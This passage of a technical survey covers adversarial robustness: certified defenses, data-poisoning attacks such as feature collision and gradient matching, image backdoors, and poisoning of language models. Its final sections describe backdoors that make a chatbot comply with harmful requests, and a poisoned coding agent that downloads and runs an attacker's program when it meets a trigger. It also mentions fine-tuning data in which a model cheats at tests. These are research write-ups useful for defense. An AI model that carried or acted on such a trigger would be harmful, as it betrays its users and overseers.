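| Added component and starting network | Starting network, lowest known score | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, lowest known score |
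|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a network from 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| A block that solves a differential equation, on a network from 2021 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component appeared to improve its network under AutoAttack, but after further attacks all three networks score lower than the ones they started from. MeanSparse replaces features close to their average with the average itself, which flattens the gradient much as rounding does, and BPDA bypasses this. The successful attack on the differential-equation block relied mostly on adversarial examples made on the starting network and transferred to the defended one. These comparisons may be slightly unfair to the new components, since nobody tailored attacks to the starting networks in the same way. Still, a gain of one or two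 points under AutoAttack is weak evidence of progress. Using the AutoAttack scores, Bunzel names the first MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%.

The attacks of Liu and colleagues, which found errors that PGD had missed, suggest that even standard gradient methods have some room to improve.

There may also be a ceiling below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

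loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants, with B and E depending on the quality of the images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing.

They then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimate that people would also score about 90% on the whole test, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer looks like its original class. An arbitrary change of 8/255 usually leaves the true class unchanged, as is generally assumed, but an attack on a robust network has to alter what the picture shows, and at 32 by 32 pixels a change of that size is sometimes enough to do so. A network that gave the same answers as people on those images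 would lose points even though its answers were correct.

By the same formula, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 processors from 2024. This estimate extrapolates roughly nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run in the study, so the exact number means little. Still, most of the remaining improvement will probably have to come from better methods.

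### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing scales to large networks better than the other methods for producing certificates. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put it into its standard form in 2019. It turns any network f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of each copy, and runs f on all the copies. It then outputs the class that f returns most often.

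Let p_A be the probability that f chooses the winning class for a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer of g then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose the noise is 0.25, and f chooses "frog" for 90% of the noisy copies and "cat" for the other 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

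R = 0.125 × 2.56 ≈ 0.32

The proof works because a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and f gives the same answers wherever they overlap. For any f, a shift of size ‖δ‖₂ can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. At a distance of 0.16, "frog" still has a probability of at least 74% and "cat" at most 26%. At 0.32 both could be at 50%, so the certificate only covers distances below 0.32.

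The proof relies on randomness, which hid the gradient in earlier defences. It does not depend on how f works internally, so f can be any size. However, f needs to be trained on noisy images, since an ordinary network classifies them badly.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f, and it requires many runs of f for each image. The probability p_A that f returns the top class under noise must be estimated from a sample, so the proof holds only with a chosen level of confidence. With 100,000 noisy copies and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, even a unanimous vote shows only that p_A is at least 0.99993. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, this caps the radius at about 0.95. More noise raises the cap but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the test images as correctly classified at an L2 radius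 of 0.5.

An L2 certificate also gives weak protection against L-infinity attacks. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by the same amount, an L2 radius of 0.32 covers changes of only about 1.5/255 per value. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per value would require a radius of 1.74.

### Certificates from bounds

Bound propagation gives certificates that hold with certainty and apply to the network itself. It starts with the range each colour value can take under the budget, then works out the range of every number in each later layer, up to the logits. If the lowest possible logit for "frog" is above the highest possible logit for every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

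Take a neuron that computes 2a − 3b + 0.5, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lowest value comes from the smallest a and the largest b:

2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.4

Its highest value, 1.4, comes from the largest a and the smallest b. ReLU leaves both ends of the range unchanged because they are positive, so the next layer receives the range from 0.4 to 1.4.

These ranges are safe but often too wide, because simple interval arithmetic does not track how the numbers depend on each other. If two neurons always output the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width accumulates from layer to layer, and for a deep network with ordinary training the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything. More careful methods track some of the dependencies but require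 more computation. Developers can also include the bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns parameters that keep the ranges narrow.

RobustBench lists a small five-layer network of this kind for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. For the network at the top of the list, AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 73.71%, but there is no comparable lower bound. However, a developer who wants a proof at this budget has to accept low accuracy even on unaltered images, of which the certified network classifies only 44.73% correctly.

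### Testing larger models

CIFAR-10 is about as simple as a robustness problem can be, because the limit on the perturbation is a number, the labels are fixed, and anyone can download the network and attack it. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that work on large language models lacks these advantages. Researchers have to decide whether a free-form answer is harmful, often using another model that also makes mistakes. Gradient methods work poorly on text, and people often succeed where automated attacks fail, so a failed automated attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. Companies also change their models without notice, which can make a test impossible to repeat. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of research may bring little real progress.

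Progress on images gives some support to this view, since raising robust accuracy from 44% to 74% took years even though the problem has none of these difficulties. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve published safeguards for language models, most of which had shown very low attack success rates in their original evaluations. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that long-known techniques for making adversarial images still mislead commercial models that answer questions about pictures.

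The *Auto-ART* tool automates part of the checking by looking for signs of gradient masking. It flagged 11 of 12 setups that researchers already knew to be masked. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from 64% to 100%, and that rate does not show how often the tool would wrongly flag a sound defence. Testing on known cases also favours the tool, because the thirteen defences broken in 2020 each needed a specially designed attack.

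## Poisoning that lowers accuracy or changes one prediction

Adversarial training and certificates protect a network against altered inputs, but both rely on sound training data. Targeted poisoning suits an attacker who can change that data but cannot alter the input they want misclassified. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants an organisation's spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but can add to the filter's training data by sending messages to people in the organisation.

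### A problem inside a problem

Poisoning is a two-level (or bilevel) optimisation problem. The attacker chooses changes Δ to the training data, the victim trains on the result, and the attacker's gain depends on the parameters that come out:

victim: θ*(Δ) = the θ that minimises (1/N) · [L(f(x₁ + Δ₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(x_N + Δ_N; θ), y_N)]

attacker, to lower accuracy: choose Δ to maximise the mean loss of f(x; θ*(Δ)) on clean images

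attacker, to change one prediction: choose Δ to minimise L(f(x_t; θ*(Δ)), y_adv)

Here x_t is the target image and y_adv is the wrong label the attacker wants for it. Δᵢ is zero for every image outside the attacker's share ρ. Some attackers can also change labels or add new examples.

For an adversarial example, θ is fixed, and one run of backpropagation computes how each colour value affects the loss. A change to a training image affects the target only through θ*, so computing its exact effect means differentiating through all of training. For one of Hong's CIFAR-10 networks, that would be about 78,000 updates. Even testing a set of poisons requires training a network on them. The attacker also usually does not know the victim's random starting parameters or the order of the training images, both of which affect θ*.

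In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) describe the direct solution as intractable for deep networks. An earlier attack, MetaPoison, approximated it by tracking the poisons' effect over only two training updates at a time, using 24 networks at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues estimate that this still required about 8,900 passes through the training data, enough to train nearly 180 of Hong's networks.

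### How much poison any learner can tolerate

Some limits apply to every learning algorithm, however the attacker solves this problem. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives examples one at a time. Each is honest with probability 1 − ρ. Otherwise it comes from an adversary who knows the learner's internal state and may supply any input with any label. Under very weak conditions on what there is to learn, no algorithm can guarantee an error below e unless

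ρ < e / (1 + e)

An accuracy of 90% therefore requires a poison rate below 1/11, or about 9.1%. More data or more computing power does not help.

A simplified version of the proof uses a spam filter that trains on 1,100 messages, 100 of them poisoned. Of the 1,000 honest messages, 100 have identical wording and the label "spam". The adversary sends 100 copies with the same wording and the label "not spam". If the wording were legitimate, the honest messages would have the label "not spam", and the adversary could produce the same data by labelling its copies "spam". No algorithm can distinguish the two cases, so whichever answer the filter gives is wrong in one of them, where it misclassifies 10% of honest mail.

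Random mistakes are much easier to overcome. If each label had a 9.1% chance of being wrong, about 91 of the 100 identical messages would still be labelled correctly, and the filter could use the majority label. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under random label noise, as long as the noise rate is below one half.

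Equivalently, at a poison rate ρ, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is ρ/(1 − ρ). Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that a predictor can halve this error if it is allowed to answer at random. In the example, the filter would label the disputed wording at random, with equal odds, and misjudge 5% of honest mail on average, whichever label is correct. Researchers had known since 1999 that no learner could do better than half, but earlier methods needed more training examples than there are possible inputs to reach it, and Blanc's needs far fewer.

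Blanc also covers stronger attackers, who see the clean training set before they decide which examples to corrupt. For a poison rate of 10%, the lowest errors that a learner can guarantee are:

| What the attacker does | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a randomly timed 10% of the examples | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Picks any 10% of the examples and replaces them | 20% | 15%, or 10% if the learner knows how inputs are distributed |
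| Picks any 10% of the examples and changes their labels | 20% | 10% |

A fixed predictor does worse than a randomized one only when single inputs are very common, like the repeated wording in the spam example. Blanc shows that when no input is common, a fixed predictor can do about as well. Photographs seldom repeat exactly, so the right-hand column is probably more relevant to image classifiers.

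### One point against a support vector machine

These figures describe the best possible learner, and a real one may do much worse. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on either side. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, trained SVMs on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, and attacked them by adding a single image:

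1. The attacker takes an image of a 7 and labels it 1.
2. The attacker trains an SVM on the 100 images and this extra one.
3. The attacker works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the SVM's loss on 500 other images.
4. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises this loss fastest, then returns to step 2 until the loss stops rising.

The third step handles the inner problem by using a known set of equations that the parameters of a trained SVM satisfy. When the extra image changes slightly, the parameters must change to keep the equations true, and solving for that change gives the derivative the attacker needs. An SVM's training problem has no false minima, and the attacker can update the old solution instead of retraining from scratch, but neither is true of deep networks.

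In the runs that Biggio and colleagues show, adding one poisoned image, just under 1% of the training data, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. An unmodified image with a wrong label did much less damage. The effect varied considerably between runs, partly because the training sets were small. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the victim's training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic but useful for a worst-case analysis.

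Random label errors seem to lower accuracy much less per image than carefully made poison does. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained a linear SVM to recognise all ten digits from 8,000 images. When they gave a random 20% of the images (1,600) wrong labels, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 79.1%, whereas one carefully made image lowered the accuracy of the smaller SVMs by more than ten percentage points. The comparison is rough, because a single image has much more influence in a training set of 100 than in one of 8,000.

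### Images that are useless for training

An attacker who wants to lower a deep network's accuracy needs a way to avoid solving the inner problem directly. Much of this work aims to protect data. People who don't want anyone to train on the photographs they publish can add imperceptible changes that make a network trained on the photographs inaccurate, while leaving the labels correct. In the usual formulation the owner alters the whole training set, so ρ is 100%.

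*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reviews one such method, NTGA, which replaces the victim's network with a formula. As a network's layers become wider, its training comes closer to a process that depends only on a fixed measure of similarity between images, called the neural tangent kernel. The formula uses this kernel to predict the average output of trained networks. The owner can therefore differentiate the prediction with respect to the images without training anything, and does not need to know which network someone will later train.

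Another method, error-minimising noise, changes the images so that the training loss is already close to zero. Training then has little left to correct, so the network learns little that is useful about the images. To make the noise, the owner alternates between training a network and adjusting the noise, both to lower the same loss.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong found that adversarial training and image transformations both weaken NTGA. This is a serious problem when NTGA is used to protect images, because the owner has to publish the images first, and whoever collects them can then try one countermeasure after another.

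### How damage grows with the poison rate

Most developers face a much smaller poison rate and need to know how quickly the damage grows with it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, begin with the loss that a victim minimises when training on mixed data:

(1 − ρ) · (clean loss) + ρ · (poison loss)

Suppose there is one parameter θ, the clean loss is ½θ² and the poison loss is ½(θ − 1)². The best value is 0 for the clean data and 1 for the poison. The slope of the mixed loss is

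(1 − ρ) · θ + ρ · (θ − 1) = θ − ρ

so training ends at θ = ρ. A poison rate of 1% shifts the parameter by 0.01 and adds ½ × 0.01² = 0.00005 to the clean loss. A rate of 10% shifts it by 0.1 and adds 0.005, which is a hundred times as much damage from ten times as much poison. The damage starts so small because the clean loss is flat at its minimum.

Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of parameters if the losses are smooth and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum. The parameters then move in proportion to ρ, and the clean loss generally rises in proportion to ρ².

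Their experiments on language models gave a different result. They trained models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text with added poison, which consisted of conversations whose replies were either random characters or French translations of English documents. They compared each model with a clean one of the same design and training length, and tested both on ordinary text. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word or piece of a word. The relative increase in perplexity followed

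increase ≈ C · ρᵃ

where a was not a whole number and changed with the size of the model and the length of training. The value of a matters to anyone who filters training data. Reducing ρ from 1% to 0.1% would cut the damage a hundredfold if a were 2, about 32-fold if it were 1.5, and only tenfold if it were 1.

A power that is not a whole number means that some assumption of the proof fails. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare, extreme examples carry part of what there is to learn, and that training ignores whatever lies beyond some cut-off τ. A higher cut-off preserves more of the clean signal but gives the poison more influence. Suppose the lost signal causes an error of τ^(−β) in the parameters and the poison causes an error of ρ · τ^γ. The two are equal when

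τ = ρ^(−1/(β + γ))

The clean loss grows with the square of the error, so a = 2β/(β + γ). If β and γ are both 1 and ρ is 1%, the cut-off is 10, each error is 0.1, and a is 1.

In a simplified regression model that Halder and colleagues could solve exactly, the power a also depended on the amount of data per parameter. In one case, a was 1 with ample data and 0.5 when the number of examples was only proportional to the number of parameters, which matched simulations. To extend this result to language models, they hypothesize that limited training time acts as the cut-off, because gradient descent learns slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

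Stopping early could also have a simpler effect, making the damage roughly proportional to ρ when ρ is small. If clean training stopped at θ = 0.1 instead of 0, a further shift of 0.01 would add 0.00105 to the loss, 21 times as much as at the minimum. Halder and colleagues argue that this cannot account for the powers they measured in the stronger models. But over a limited range of poison rates, the sum of a linear term and a squared term can closely resemble a single power between 1 and 2. The evidence that damage departs from ρ² is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular cause.

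### Feature collision

An attacker could change one prediction by adding the target image to the training set with the wrong label, but anyone who checked the labels would notice. Shafahi and colleagues therefore made clean-label poisons, which are poisoned images whose labels look correct. The attacker can leave these images on the web for a developer to collect and the developer's staff to label.

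Their first attack is aimed at transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network that someone else has trained, freezes every layer but the last, and trains a new last layer for the task at hand. The frozen layers turn an image x into a list of features, φ(x). Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a particular photograph of a fish, t, as a dog:

1. The attacker chooses a photograph of a dog, b, as the base.
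2. Starting from b, the attacker searches for the image x that minimises ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖². The first term draws the features of x towards those of the fish, and the second keeps x looking like the dog. Each round takes a gradient step on the first term and then moves the image part of the way back towards b.
3. The image enters the training set, where a person labels it "dog".
4. The developer trains the last layer, which learns to classify the features of this image as "dog". The fish has almost the same features, so the network now classifies it as a dog too.

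Shafahi and colleagues attacked 1,099 test images, one at a time, without altering them. Each attack used a single poisoned image among 1,801 training images. The model misclassified every one of the targeted test images, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Accuracy on the test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

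This perfect score depended on the last layer having more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images, which let it fit every image exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that attackers cannot generally expect to succeed every time.

When they retrained all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, a single poison failed. The earlier layers learned to tell the poison and the target apart, and moved the poison's features back among those of its own class. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisons made from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each:

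new base = 0.3 · t + 0.7 · b

The network could no longer separate the target from all the poisons, so it moved the target's features towards the wrong class along with them. In 30 trials, about 60% of attacks meant to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded, so the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. The blend can also change a colour value by as much as 0.3, nearly ten times the usual limit of 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues say that the blend is often hard to see in such small images, but a change this large only loosely counts as imperceptible.

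Feature collision also requires a good guess at the victim's φ, because a poison that matches the target in one network's features may be far from it in another's. To reduce this problem, *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes poisons made against several networks at once, with the distances rescaled so that no single network dominates.

### Gradient matching

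Feature collision works much less well when the victim trains a deep network from scratch, because φ does not exist until training is under way. Geiping and colleagues therefore match gradients instead of features. If the victim did train on the target with the wrong label, that example would contribute the gradient

g_t = ∇θ L(f(x_t; θ), y_adv)

The attacker cannot insert that example, but can alter other images so that their combined gradient, g_p, points in the same direction. A training step of −η · g_p changes the attacker's loss by approximately

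−η · (g_t · g_p)

For a model with two parameters, if g_t = (3, 4) and g_p = (0.5, 1), their dot product is 5.5. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 would then lower the loss on the mislabelled target by about 0.055, even though the target is not in the training data.

To make an image of an otter pass for a dog, the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker trains a network on clean data and freezes θ.
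2. The attacker computes g_t for the otter with the label "dog".
3. The attacker picks a small number of dog images from the training set and adds random changes within the perturbation budget.
4. The attacker randomly shifts, crops and sometimes mirrors these images, as the victim's training is likely to do, and computes their combined gradient g_p with the correct label, "dog".
5. The attacker computes the mismatch, 1 − (g_t · g_p)/(‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖), which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.
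6. The attacker differentiates the mismatch with respect to the colour values, changes the images to reduce it, and moves any value outside the budget back to the edge.
7. After many such steps, and several restarts from new random changes, the attacker keeps the set of images with the smallest mismatch.

The poisoned images still look like dogs and are labelled "dog". The mismatch depends only on the gradients' direction, because their length varies greatly during training and no fixed set of images could match it throughout. The sixth step requires differentiating a gradient, but only once per step and only for the poisoned images. The whole search takes about as much computation as one pass through the training data, compared with about 8,900 passes for MetaPoison.

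Geiping and colleagues also analysed when this should work. The attacker's loss keeps falling if the victim's steps are small enough and the full training gradient, including the contribution of the clean images, stays sufficiently aligned with g_t. The attack cannot guarantee this alignment, because it aligns the gradients only at the parameters θ of a network already trained on clean data, while the victim starts from different random parameters and passes through many others.

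Experiments show that the alignment can carry over to the victim's network well enough for the attack to work. Geiping and colleagues changed 0.1% of the ImageNet training images by at most 8/255 and caused a chosen misclassification in a standard network trained from scratch. They describe this as the first such result on the full dataset. Their attacker knew the design of the victim's network but not its starting parameters, the order of its data or its random crops.

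### How success depends on the test

A success rate for one of these attacks means little without the conditions of the test. In 2021 Schwarzschild and colleagues published a common benchmark for targeted poisoning and backdoor attacks. Khan and Abusaqer report that it showed an attack's performance could vary substantially with the training procedure, network design and dataset. Geiping and colleagues compared gradient matching with other attacks on the benchmark's CIFAR-10 tests, and gradient matching did significantly better.

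The success rate also depends on the choice of target. Shafahi and colleagues attacked the 50 airplanes that their network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, and succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for randomly chosen airplanes. This supports the objection by Xu and colleagues to averaging over random targets. Results also depend on the definition of success. Shafahi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target the intended wrong label, rather than any wrong label.

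The best version of an attack may depend on the network. Geiping and colleagues found that matching only the direction of the gradients worked very well on most of their networks, but matching both direction and length worked better on small, narrow ones.

Evaluations from 2026 show a similar dependence for attacks that lower accuracy. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, giving 20% of the digits random wrong labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, by 7.1 percentage points. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell by less than one point. The linear SVM lost less accuracy than logistic regression on digits but more on pictures of clothing. These were small tests with one random seed and no deep networks.

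Hapuarachchi and Xiong studied deep networks. They note that NTGA's inventors had compared it with only two other attacks. In a wider comparison, several newer attacks lowered accuracy more than NTGA did.

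## Backdoors and the poisoning of language models

Targeted poisoning changes predictions only for inputs that the attacker picked before training. A backdoor lets the attacker choose inputs after training, because the trigger is meant to work on any suitable input that contains it. Researchers first showed backdoors in image classifiers, but much of the recent work concerns language models, which train on more web text than anyone could check by hand.

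### How a network learns a trigger

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays another company to train a network or downloads a pretrained one. The customer specifies the network's design, tests it on private images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A dishonest trainer wants the network to pass this test but give wrong answers on inputs that contain the trigger.

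A trainer could easily build a backdoor if they were able to add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. When the network's design is fixed, the same weights have to both classify ordinary images and respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues trained a network to do this by poisoning its training data. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger to each copy, gave the copies the label the attacker wanted, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. For handwritten digits, the trigger was a small bright mark in a corner that is always dark in ordinary images.

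The dark corner makes the trigger easy to learn. In a layer that connects every input to every neuron, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If a pixel is zero in every clean image, only the poisoned copies change its weights. Suppose a picture of a 7 produces a logit of 9 for "7" and 2 for "1", and training on the copies has given the corner pixel a weight that adds 10 to the logit for "1" when the mark is present. The marked picture is then classified as a "1", by 12 to 9, while the unmarked picture is still classified as a "7" because its corner pixel is zero and adds nothing.

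The separation is less clear in Gu and colleagues' network, because its convolutional layers share weights between positions, but some filters in the first layer still seemed to respond only to the trigger. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making the network mislabel one digit as another. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without poisoned images, and at least 99.9% of the images with the trigger received the attacker's label.

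### Why an accuracy test misses it

Clean accuracy and the attack success rate can both be close to 100%, because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger. A larger test set from the same source would not reveal the backdoor.

Gu and colleagues repeated the attack on a network that finds American road signs in photographs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They tested three networks, each with a different picture the size of a sticky note as its trigger. The networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs bearing their trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned data. One of them also misclassified a real stop sign with a sticky note on it, with 95% confidence.

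The averages hide a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% in the network without a backdoor to between 76.3% and 84.7% in the three with backdoors. A customer who compared the classes one by one might have become suspicious, but would have needed a network without a backdoor for comparison.

Retraining weakened a backdoor without removing it. Gu and colleagues took a network whose trigger caused random errors and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. On Swedish signs with the trigger, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a network retrained from one without a backdoor. On clean signs, it was slightly more accurate than that network.

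### Triggers in text

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers first pretrain it on a huge collection of mostly web text. They then post-train it on smaller, more carefully chosen data to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Pretraining text has no separate labels for a poisoner to falsify. Instead, the words after the trigger serve as the label, because the model learns to predict them.

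Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish triggers that are inserted words or characters from triggers that are broader properties of the text, such as a particular sentence structure. The behaviour a trigger sets off, often called the payload, can be a fixed output or something more general, such as insulting the user. They count changes to the training procedure as model poisoning. The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* could make such changes, but someone who posts text on the web can only poison data.

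### A number of documents or a share of the data

Earlier research on pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Even 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus is 260 million tokens, so the attack seemed to become less practical as models grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

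They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times.

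The payload was gibberish, so a poisoned document started like an ordinary one and turned into random tokens after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This more than twentyfold difference in the poison rate had little effect on the result.

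Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different payload. They took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. Poison rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. When many of these examples fell into the same training batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

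They also poisoned fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example conversations. The target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that normally refuses harmful requests, and the backdoor made it comply when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. Souly and colleagues fitted this formula to the success rate, where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples:

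success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

For a success rate of 80%, the fitted formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, though the researchers warn that other formulas might fit about as well. When they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, it needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80%, again with datasets from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number stays roughly constant only for a given training procedure. Lowering the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90.

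### What further clean training does

The language-switching backdoor faded slowly when Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, and how fast it faded depended on how they had spread the poison. In the Llama experiments, a long run of clean fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero when all the poison came at the start.

Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching models with the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and about 100 such examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. But these examples targeted the exact behaviour the poison had taught, which a developer would not normally know. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor from 250 documents would survive realistic post-training.

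Extra clean text during training does little to weaken a backdoor, probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it barely changes how the model responds to the trigger. Clean text does directly correct mistakes on ordinary text, which probably explains why Halder and colleagues found that general damage to a language model rises with the poison rate ρ.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*. They fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with an instruction to care only about passing the tests. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. When they mixed in clean examples with an ordinary instruction, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned,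 the rate rose to 16% under the original instruction but did not change under an ordinary one.

They explain this with a regression model, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a score for bad behaviour depends on the type of task, a feature of size 2 with weight a, and on the trigger, a feature of size 1 with weight b. In the poisoned examples both are always present and the score should be 1:

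2a + b = 1

Training tends to favour small weights, and the smallest that fit are a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. On a different task, the trigger alone then gives a score of only 0.2. Clean examples have the same type of task without the trigger, and their score should be 0:

2a = 0

Now a has to be 0 and b has to be 1, so the trigger alone gives a score of 1. The effect requires clean data that resemble the poison in everything but the trigger, and Clarke and colleagues demonstrated it only in small models on datasets they built for the purpose. But it means that a developer cannot always judge a set of examples without knowing what else the model will train on.

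### Backdoors in agents that run commands

A backdoored language model that can run commands on a computer could do more serious harm than one that only produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor from pretraining could survive the training that turns a model into such an agent. The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

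Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which were poison. They then post-trained the models only on clean data, starting with example tasks and conversations, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally command-line tasks that a program could mark automatically.

They used two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which might appear in a user's own request. The ordinary trigger is an exception to NIST's statement that backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data, because the victim supplies it.

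For each prompt, Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. They argue that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. They also reported the average success rate for a single try. After all the post-training, the results were:

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, any of 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
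|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

On a single try, the agent obeys the ordinary trigger about half the time and the rare trigger less than 2% of the time, so the 92.7% figure is not the rate at which it obeys on each try.

The two measures together also show that success is uneven across prompts. In one run of the largest model, the rare trigger worked on 3.96% of single tries. If every prompt had that same chance, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries would be

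1 − (1 − 0.0396)³² ≈ 73%

The actual share was 20.0%, so the backdoor must have worked repeatedly on some prompts and hardly ever on most.

Each number in the table is an average of three training runs, whose results often differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, they ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The averages for the ordinary trigger clearly rise with model size, but the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

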